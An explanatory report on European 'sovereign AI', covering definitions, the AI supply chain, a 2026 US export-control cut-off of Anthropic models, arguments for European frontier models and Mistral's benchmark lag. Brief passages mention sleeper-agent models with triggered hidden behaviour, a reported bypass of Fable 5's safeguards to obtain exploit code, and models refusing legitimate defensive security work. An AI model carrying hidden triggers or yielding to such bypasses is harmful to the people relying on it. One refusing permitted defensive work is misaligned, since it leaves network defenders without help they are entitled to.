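# Sovereign AI in Europe: The Case for Its Own Frontier Models, the Gaps in Compute, Money and Talent, and the Effect of Regulation

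## What does "sovereign AI" mean?

Sovereign AI is the ability of a country or region to obtain, run and control the AI it relies on without a foreign state or company being able to cut off access. In Europe the idea grew out of worry about dependence, because most of the advanced AI that Europeans use comes from American companies and runs on American-designed chips, often in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Some European politicians, founders and researchers conclude that Europe must train its own advanced models. Others would buy access to existing models, adapt those that anyone can download, and spend the money saved on adopting AI.

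Both camps call their goal sovereignty. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares defining the term to nailing jelly to a wall. It traces the difficulty to older disputes over "data" and "digital" sovereignty, which never produced a stable definition either. The vague term helps politicians build broad coalitions because it commits nobody to anything in particular, but it also hides what each version of sovereignty would cost. Telling the versions apart takes some knowledge of how companies build and supply AI.

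### Training, inference and what they need

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, translate a contract or summarise a medical record. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is probably well behind it now. Laws need a more stable definition, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that they mostly rely on the number of computing operations used to build the model. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Because developers use more computing power each year, a model can exceed the threshold and still be far behind the best.

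Training is the process of building a model. A developer feeds a very large body of text, images and other data through a neural network, and computers adjust the network's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", to improve its predictions. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on many thousands of connected chips, and the result is a file of weights. Inference is running the trained model. Each time somebody asks a question, chips use the weights to compute an answer. Training is a huge upfront cost, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. If the developer publishes the file, the model is "open-weight", and anyone with suitable machines can run it without training a model themselves.

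A country can seek control at either stage, training or inference, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*. Control over training lets it influence which data shape the model. Control over inference keeps the service running and users' data in the country, and a country that could never train a leading model may still control inference.

Both stages need specialised chips, data centres to house, cool and connect them, and a great deal of electricity. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, cites a projection that data centres will use about 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, more than double their present consumption. Training also needs a large amount of text, which is much scarcer in some languages than in others. English makes up nearly half of Common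 Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and Arabic less than 1%. The data needed for inference is mostly the user's own, such as a patient's records. Both stages also need skilled people. It is easy to underestimate how many, because organisations that use a model need staff who can tell when it goes wrong, in addition to the researchers who trained it.

### Who supplies what

The industry describes AI as a "stack" in which each layer depends on the one below. Near the bottom are the machines that make chips. The hardest step is printing circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can do it. ASML gives Europe its strongest position in the stack, though American and Japanese firms supply much of the other chipmaking equipment.

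One company usually designs a chip and another manufactures it. Nvidia, in California, leads the design of AI chips, and factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's, make nearly all the advanced ones. Four companies from Taiwan, South Korea and China take about 90% of all contract chipmaking revenue, according to *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain. The EU produces around 10% of the world's semiconductors of all kinds, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), and it depends on the United States and East Asia for AI chips.

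The data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out come next. Song and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, with most of the remaining 10% in Europe. A data centre in Europe may still belong to an American firm. Three American cloud companies hold over 70% of the European market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% five years later and has not recovered, according to figures in the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

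American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in models. Chinese developers come second, and several of them, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France. Applications, the software that a bank or a hospital uses, are built on top of the models. American and Chinese firms also invest the most in applications, but their lead looks less settled. Song and colleagues argue that countries with strong health systems, banks or factories can build applications that rivals would struggle to copy. The World Economic Forum expects $1.5 trillion a year to go to applications by 2030, compared with about $400 billion for infrastructure and $300 billion for models.

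### Three meanings

Under the most demanding definition of sovereign AI, a state is sovereign to the degree that it builds, owns and can reproduce every layer of the AI stack. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes this as the dominant view in policy and scholarship, and adds that only the United States, and to a lesser extent China, can qualify. Applied strictly, no country meets the definition, since even the United States needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. The European Commission still wants Europe to progress "towards a full European technology stack".

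In a narrower sense, sovereign AI means owning a frontier model, regardless of who makes the chips it runs on. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes pooling European money and talent in one large project, modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so that Europe could build frontier models itself. The Commission's proposed law would also support projects that develop frontier models "as strategic assets".

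The loosest meaning is secure access together with the power to switch supplier. In his foreword to Song and colleagues' paper, Tony Blair calls sovereignty "the ability to act strategically", with agency and choice, in a world of mutual dependence. The paper then sorts a government's options at each layer into "control" (own it or command it), "steer" (shape it through rules, purchasing and standards) and "depend" (rely on foreigners, preferably on negotiated terms). It recommends a mixture. The World Economic Forum's definition is close to this: the ability of economies to shape, deploy and govern AI in line with their own values, while keeping control, flexibility and resilience through local investment and trusted partners. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, used a brisker phrase in July 2026 when it published the findings of more than 100 experts.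 The goal in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) is for Europe to be better able to "access, choose, control and benefit from" frontier models, whoever makes them. (The findings are the experts' and do not bind the Commission.)

None of these definitions requires a home-built model, and critics object to this. The Stanford researchers warn that the softer notion may create a false sense of security, because the vendors keep the leverage. Switching vendors also protects a buyer only if the alternatives lie beyond the same government's reach. A firm that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is just as exposed to Washington as before. Falling back on a weaker model has drawbacks too, since the experts whom the AI Office consulted called models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute for those on it. To get around these problems,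 RAND Europe (2025) advised the Commission to build infrastructure that others cannot do without and use it to bargain for continued access.

Sellers have their own reasons to use the word "sovereign". Nvidia was one of the earliest and main promoters of "sovereign AI", according to research cited in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), and a government that wants its own AI buys a lot of Nvidia chips. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told governments that they could have sovereign AI by adopting the American stack, according to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* covers the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concludes that they often rearrange a customer's dependence on these companies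 without ending it.

Most serious treatments now speak of degrees. Singh and Sengupta turn this into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data ($D$), compute ($C$), control over models ($M$) and fit with local norms and languages ($N$), and add the scores up with weights that sum to 1:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Two governments with identical assets can then reach different verdicts, simply because one cares more about models and the other about data. Singh and Sengupta also give each country a level of openness to foreign technology, $O$, between 0 and 1. The benefits of openness grow more and more slowly, as $g\ln(1+kO)$, while the exposure to foreign pressure grows in a straight line, as $pO$. If $\alpha$ is the weight a government puts on sovereignty and $\lambda$ its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness works out at

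$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

whenever that falls between 0 and 1. A government that comes to fear a cut-off more (a higher $\lambda$ or $p$) should open up less, and closing the door entirely makes sense only when even the first step of openness costs more than it brings.

The curves are assumptions that nobody has fitted to data, so they show where the disagreement lies but don't resolve it. The sum also lets a high score for data make up for a low one for compute, but a service with no chips can't run, however good its data. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats the layers more like a chain, in which losing control at one layer limits control at every layer above it. The chain seems the better model for working out who can cut whom off.

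### One hospital, several verdicts

A hospital in Munich could download an open-weight Chinese model, install it on its own servers with Nvidia chips, and use it to draft discharge letters. Patient records would never leave the building.

If sovereign AI means owning every layer, the hospital's system does not qualify. The model is Chinese, the chips were designed in the US and made in Taiwan, and about the only European technology involved is the ASML equipment in a Taiwanese factory. The system also fails if sovereignty means owning a frontier model, since no European trained this one. It does fairly well if sovereignty means secure access. The weights are on the hospital's own disks, so neither the Chinese government nor the developer can withdraw them, and the chips would keep working if the US banned further sales. The hospital could move to a French or American open-weight model without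 anyone's permission, though this would take testing and some engineering. A neighbouring hospital that sends its questions over the internet to the best American model probably gets better letters, but its supplier could end the service overnight.

The Munich hospital's position still has weaknesses. It will need new chips in a few years, and it will have to get a new model as the current one ages. Singh and Sengupta stress that control can be lost through updates and links to outside services long after installation. The hospital may also not know what training put into the model, even though it holds the file. Song and colleagues mention "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and models that may suggest less secure code to a geopolitical adversary. Finally, the hospital needs staff who can run the system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* separates legal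 sovereignty (ownership, jurisdiction, access rights) from operational sovereignty (being able to observe the system, decide and act), and a hospital with servers but no engineers has only the legal kind.

Even "sovereign compute" can mean three things, depending on whether people judge it by where the machines are, who owns them or who supplied the chips. The hospital's servers are in Germany and German-owned, but their chips come from an American supplier. If the hospital instead rented capacity in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, only the location would still be German.

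The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would turn some of these distinctions into law, with four levels of assurance for cloud services to the public sector. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Covington, sets them out:

- Level 1 requires infrastructure and customer data in the EU, which leaves room for an American-owned provider.
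- Level 2 adds staff and operations in the EU, together with safeguards against foreign access to data and foreign sanctions.
- Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries.
- Level 4 drops the exception and demands effective control over the software as well.

Healthcare is among the sectors where a member state's risk assessment could call for more than level 1. The criteria the Commission lists cover software, data, staff, location and cybersecurity. They do not include the chips' country of origin, so a French cloud running on Nvidia hardware could score well.

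### Who decides in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and runs the common programmes. The AI Office is part of the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, then amend and adopt the laws as equals. The four levels are still only a proposal. The member states hold much of what a frontier project would need, including most public money, building permits and responsibility for national security. Under the proposed Act, the Commission could name a "frontier AI priority project" only if at least three member states took part and pooled computing time for it. Member states can be slow to agree even on definitions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) records that they failed to settle what a "sovereign cloud" must be when they tried to write a cybersecurity certificate for one.

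Much of the present agenda goes back to the Draghi report. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote *The future of European competitiveness* at the Commission's request and published it in September 2024. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation and had to become more competitive while depending less on others. The Commission, which cites the report, says the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

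On cloud and AI, Draghi called for more computing capacity at home and a foothold in areas that require sovereignty, such as security and encryption. The Commission's definition of June 2026 is broader, covering the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies as well as the diversification of suppliers, and it rules out isolation and protectionism. The same paragraph therefore includes both the full stack and the freedom to choose among foreign suppliers.

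## Why would Europe want frontier models of its own?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries that cannot build frontier models must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". A country that adopts American or Chinese models becomes dependent, because the state behind the supplier can copy sensitive data, hold back the best versions, worsen the terms of trade or stop the service. A country that protects itself by using less AI becomes weak, because others use AI to pull ahead in productivity, science and military power. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same choice, between deep dependence and marginalisation. Two people worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

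Advocates propose that Europe build its own frontier model to escape dependence on foreign ones. How much Europe needs one depends on how harmful that dependence would be, and their arguments on this point vary widely in strength.

### Another government can cut off access

Until June 2026 this danger was mostly hypothetical. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 blocks fewer of them, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in its Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in software.

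Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. Export controls limit the sale of sensitive goods or technology to foreigners, and Washington had already used them on advanced chips. This directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the most significant American step so far to restrict advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government vetting of such models voluntary.

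Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, one of them Chinese, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

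In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, the stronger model, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access with no notice and no date for its return. ENISA had probably not started using the model, since the same article says it was still in talks days earlier. The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

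The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed again why Europe needed technological sovereignty. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the most advanced models. He expected results within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, said the "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis and urged France and Europe to build their own capacity for frontier research.

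On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, quick reports of security problems and computing power for government tests.

One objection is that the control was not aimed at Europe. The Commerce Department was worried about hacking, and the White House adviser David Sacks said the administration wanted the problem fixed and the control lifted "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). American and European users lost Fable 5 for the same period, which was less than three weeks. It had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it, and they could fall back on older Claude models or on OpenAI's.

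Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, finds the lack of hostile intent more worrying than hostility would have been. Washington wanted to stop one model quickly and used the harshest tool available, and Leicht thinks nobody seriously considered the effect on allies. It is harder for Europe to bargain with a government that was not thinking about it than with one that wants something from it.

Access was also restored less fully than the July headlines implied. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive 5.1 before launch either, a first for the institute with a major model. Anthropic has not explained why. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before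 its release at about the same time, so this may have been a single decision rather than a policy. But the Commerce Department can still withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The June 2026 cut-off is therefore good evidence that Europe can lose access overnight, but much weaker evidence that the loss would last. European researchers drew opposite conclusions from it in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts, tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company was obeying the US government, so the promise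 of access would have to come from Washington.

### The owner of the model takes the profits

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, makes an economic case for European frontier models. In "Build or surrender", an essay posted on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026, he called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". Europe made the same mistake with the internet, he wrote, and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may use it for and which versions stay available. Five days later, Mensch said on a talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that applications built on foreign ones would create a trade deficit problem.

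Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports a more concrete example from Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL. Companies that write software now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. A salary in Munich is taxed and mostly spent in Germany, whereas a subscription to an American model sends the money abroad.

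Both men run firms that would gain from a European push. Mistral, which investors valued at €21 billion in September, plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital. On the other side, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argues that the gains lie in using frontier AI. The head of the Swedish company Legora makes the same argument, but Legora also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI tools to lawyers and would like good models to be cheap.

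The €260 billion is spent on cloud services and software, not AI models, so it supports Mensch's argument only if models become as hard to switch as cloud services. They might not, because an application can often switch models with some testing, while moving a company's databases from one cloud to another is slow and expensive.

Abecassis and colleagues expect the model market to concentrate because markets with such high upfront costs tend to end up with a few winners. If they are right, owning a winner would be very valuable, but owning the fifth-place developer would not help Europe much. Leicht doubts that even second place would be profitable, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI was renting out its chips to Anthropic in mid-2026. The profit argument therefore depends on a concentrated market, in which a European developer would have to be among the leaders to make money.

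### Armies and power grids need models that nobody else controls

Abecassis and colleagues argue that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not rely on AI systems whose owners can revoke access. A bank that loses its AI supplier can go back to slower methods for a month, but an air defence unit may not be able to. Downloading a model only partly solves this problem. The licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

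Mythos is the sort of model they have in mind. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. By June it had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. Whoever has such a model first can repair their own systems, or attack somebody else's, before others can do the same. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help America's National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

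The American government's behaviour supports the argument. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. If Washington won't let a domestic supplier set conditions, a European defence ministry has more reason to worry about a supplier that answers to Washington.

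Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, accept the danger but reject the remedy. They take the idea of "latency" from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the reactors, the plutonium and the engineers to make them fairly quickly. Europe could likewise prepare to build a "good enough" model in a crisis without running at the frontier in peacetime. A coalition of willing countries would

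- run a permanent programme that adapts leading open-weight models,
- pay for shared datasets and computing power,
- keep people who know every step of model-building,
- practise switching suppliers in public services, and
- agree in advance what counts as a crisis.

This would cost far less than racing at the front, and the engineers would be useful in the meantime. The weak point is time, since an emergency programme started on 12 June would probably have produced nothing before Fable 5 came back. In a longer cut-off, the emergency model would be built from whatever open-weight model was available and might be well behind what an opponent was using. Latency looks adequate for keeping hospitals and ministries running, but doubtful for a contest in cyberattack and defence.

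### Languages, values and knowing how a model was made

Developers decide which texts a model learns from and which behaviour training rewards or suppresses. Abecassis and colleagues point out that these choices carry over into every application built on the model. A company that dislikes them can switch supplier, but a citizen cannot opt out of a tax office or public hospital that uses the model.

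The language argument does not establish a need for frontier models. Ward-Jackson and McBride describe Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which further trained open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Europeans could do the same for Estonian or Maltese. The shortage of text in small languages would hamper a European developer as much as a foreign one. On values, the EU can also legislate, and its laws apply to American models sold in Europe. The Commission's spokesperson said in July that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" in talks with Washington.

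A better argument concerns knowledge. It comes from Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev, who lead research groups at two centres of the Helmholtz Association, Germany's large network of public laboratories. Cyron and Jitsev, in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, open frontier models, give four reasons:

1. Europe needs secure access to the most advanced capabilities. Publishers decide afresh with each release whether to share the weights, and there is as yet no evidence that anyone can adapt an older free model to match the next generation.
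2. Europe needs to understand the risks. A model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, which are extremely hard to deduce from the finished weights. Cyron and Jitsev think that only people who have built some frontier models can assess others properly.
3. Builders see new opportunities first. They also influence what the next generation looks like, and can keep it to themselves for as long as they wish.
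4. Public science needs an open pipeline, meaning a documented and repeatable way of training such a model. Without one, most experts outside the leading companies cannot study how these systems come about.

The second and fourth reasons don't require Europe to win customers or lead the rankings. A publicly documented model would teach researchers a lot even if it trailed the best by some months. But it would not show them what Anthropic or DeepSeek did with their own data, so Europeans who kept using those companies' models would still be trusting them without fully knowing how they were made. Cyron and Jitsev work in the kind of laboratory that would receive the money, so their argument calls for the same caution as that of Mensch, who has an interest in Mistral.

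### AI that speeds up AI research

The last argument is that a small lead may become permanent if AI systems can do much of the work of developing better AI, because whoever has the best system would then improve fastest. Abecassis and colleagues warn that this would widen the lead over open-weight models and "fast-followers", developers that try to stay a fixed, short time behind the frontier.

According to Leicht, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, already write and run much of the code in a leading laboratory, and he expects them to outnumber the human workers there in 2027. The laboratory can keep its best agents for itself. He says Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models.

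As a hypothetical example, suppose that the leader's agents let it do eighteen months of research in a year, while a follower with weaker agents does a little over fourteen. A six-month lead, measured in research done, then grows to almost ten months in one year, even if the follower makes no mistakes.

So far, developers behind the frontier have usually been able to narrow the gap. Chinese developers almost certainly closed much of theirs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, according to the French AI and Digital Council. Researchers who change employers also take methods with them. Leicht expects both channels to narrow, because outsiders cannot distil a model that only the US government and a few favoured buyers may use, and companies increasingly separate their teams, which limits what a departing researcher can pass on. Negele and colleagues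 think AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, but stress that this estimate is very uncertain.

The argument that a lead compounds also counts against a European project, because such a lead is harder to close. A new project would have no frontier agents of its own and would have to rent American ones to get started, which Leicht expects to be among its hardest problems. If the lead has compounded far enough, Europe may already be too late. Abecassis and colleagues answer that acting early is a cheap hedge, because Europe would still have useful data centres and better-trained people if progress stalled. The hedge may not stay cheap at the scale they have in mind.

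### The premises

Leicht is sceptical of European frontier models, but he thinks the logic of the case for them is sound and the dispute is about its premises. The conclusion follows only if at least five things are all true.

1. The best models must be much more valuable than those several months behind. If they aren't, open-weight models would do for most purposes.
2. Foreign access must be unreliable in a way that contracts, trade threats and a choice of suppliers cannot repair.
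3. Europe must be unable to wait. If it could build a good enough model after a cut-off, preparing to do so would be cheaper.
4. Europe must be able to reach the frontier and stay there, for which Leicht's rough estimate is $500 billion over four years. He thinks that falling short would defeat the purpose: when access is locked down a second-rate model doesn't help, and when it isn't, importing is better.
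5. The project itself must not depend on something that Washington can withhold as easily as a model.

Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any single country can satisfy the fourth premise. They think buying closed models, adopting open ones and backing national champions each sacrifice too much capability, independence or money. They therefore propose a partnership of middle-sized AI powers, including some outside Europe. Europe would then depend on its partners, but Abecassis and colleagues expect this to be safer than depending on one state, because members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the model from anyone.

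The second and fifth premises are in tension. The more readily Washington cuts off models, the more likely it is to cut off chips to a project meant to replace them. Abecassis and colleagues concede that their plan assumes continued access to hardware sold mostly by American companies. Leicht proposes that Europe and its allies threaten to withhold what American chipmakers need, including ASML's machines. He calls this a "highly risky bet" because it would use up Europe's best bargaining power.

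## How far behind are European models?

The best European model is Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026. It probably trails the best American models by eight months or more, and it also trails several Chinese models that anyone can download. These comparisons rest on benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks and score the answers in the same way. Converting the scores into months takes a few more steps, and the resulting figure leaves out a lot.

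### From scores to months

Suppose an open-weight model comes out with a score of $s$. Look up the first day, $t(s)$, on which the public could use a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) that scored at least $s$. If $r$ is the open model's release date, its lag is

$$L = r - t(s)$$

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far behind major open-weight models released since May 2024 were at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

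The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, changes its tests from one version to the next, so nobody can compare a score from last year with one from today. Raschka therefore used the firm's Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. In its simplest form, a candidate of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

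$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

Models that took different tests can then share one scale, provided that the tests overlap enough. Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 are:

| Model | Developer | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Moonshot, China | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
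| Ergo (open-weight) | Amazon, US | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

A model's lag keeps growing after its release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed.

Other indexes give similar results for the best open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimates their average lag since January 2026 at four months; its earlier estimate was three.

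### Where Mistral stands

Raschka gives no figure for Mistral, but Large 4 must be more than 93 days behind, because Kimi led all open-weight models. The Intelligence Index offers a way to compare the two. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Large 4 at 26, which is 32 points below the 58 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored in late October, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated French news summary. Kimi trails the top closed models by only 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

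If Kimi's gap of 11 or 12 points corresponds to a lag of three months, Mistral's gap of 32 points corresponds to about eight and a half. This conversion is crude because the frontier does not advance at a steady speed, and a point may be easier to gain at the bottom of the index than at the top. It also probably understates Mistral's lag, since Fable 5.2 had overtaken Opus 5.5 by December.

An earlier estimate was similar. In December 2025, a paper by Negele and colleagues from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The research ended in November 2025, just before Mistral released its previous flagship. On this evidence, Europe's best developer has improved about as fast as American developers for a year but has not caught up.

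### What the months leave out

Public tests overstate some models' abilities because developers can train on the published questions, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

The preview version of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). On 27 October Artificial Analysis revised the index so that 60% of its tests were private or had secret answers, and the preview's score fell to 25. According to Le Fil IA, twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The models that fell may have been trained on the public questions,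 or the new tests may simply be harder, which would lower weaker models' scores even without such training.

The calculation also starts from the day the public could use a closed model, though Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Companies buying AI can ignore this, but defence ministries can't, because their opponents may have access to the private versions.

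The same lag in months can represent different amounts of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A developer that has stayed three months behind throughout would now trail by nearly twice as much capability as it did before the speed-up.

Finally, a capable model is no use for a task it refuses. Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then repairing real software vulnerabilities, the highest of any model. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, points out that Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they declined the task. The result therefore partly reflects refusal policies, but refusals matter to people defending a network. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's security team turned to Anthropic's models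 for help. Those models refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. The company published the weights of its first model, Mistral 7B, that year. Its next success, Mixtral, raised hopes in December 2023 that open models would soon match OpenAI's GPT-4. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, OpenAI then pulled ahead again with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

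In December 2025, Mistral released Large 3 and three small models under a licence that let anyone use them commercially (Mistral, 2025). Small 4 followed in March 2026. These models were not close to the frontier. On the current Intelligence Index, Small 4 scores 4 and the larger Medium 3.5 scores 5. Large 4 scores 26, the company's biggest improvement in some time.

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each fragment of text, because it sends the fragment to a few specialised parts of the network. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, using text in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. The computing cluster is in France and draws 10 megawatts. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that this was "a fraction of what all the competitors use". If so, the result is impressive for the money.

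Mistral's claims about the model need some trimming:

- Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. Its own charts show a lead of 0.4 percentage points over DeepSeek on one test and one point over Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0. On the latter Large 4 scored 41%, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.
- Stock also called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but the company's chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index puts DeepSeek at 57%, Xiaomi at 56% and Large 4 at 51%.
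- In a blind comparison of code, human graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese open models. They preferred Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.
- None of these charts includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out six days later.

The licence has also become stricter. Anyone may download and adapt Large 4, but a company that wants to sell it as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral.

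In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. Kobie (2026), in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, calls it the largest equity round by a European technology company. Samsung led the round with the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with private investors. Mensch said the aim was to train "bigger and faster models".

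Mistral plans to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, a hundred times the size of the cluster that trained Large 4. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* explains how it hopes to fill this capacity. Companies commit to buying computing time for several years, and their combined commitments help justify construction that none of them could support alone. The heads of ASML and the travel technology company Amadeus have endorsed the plan. Reaching one gigawatt depends on those customers signing.

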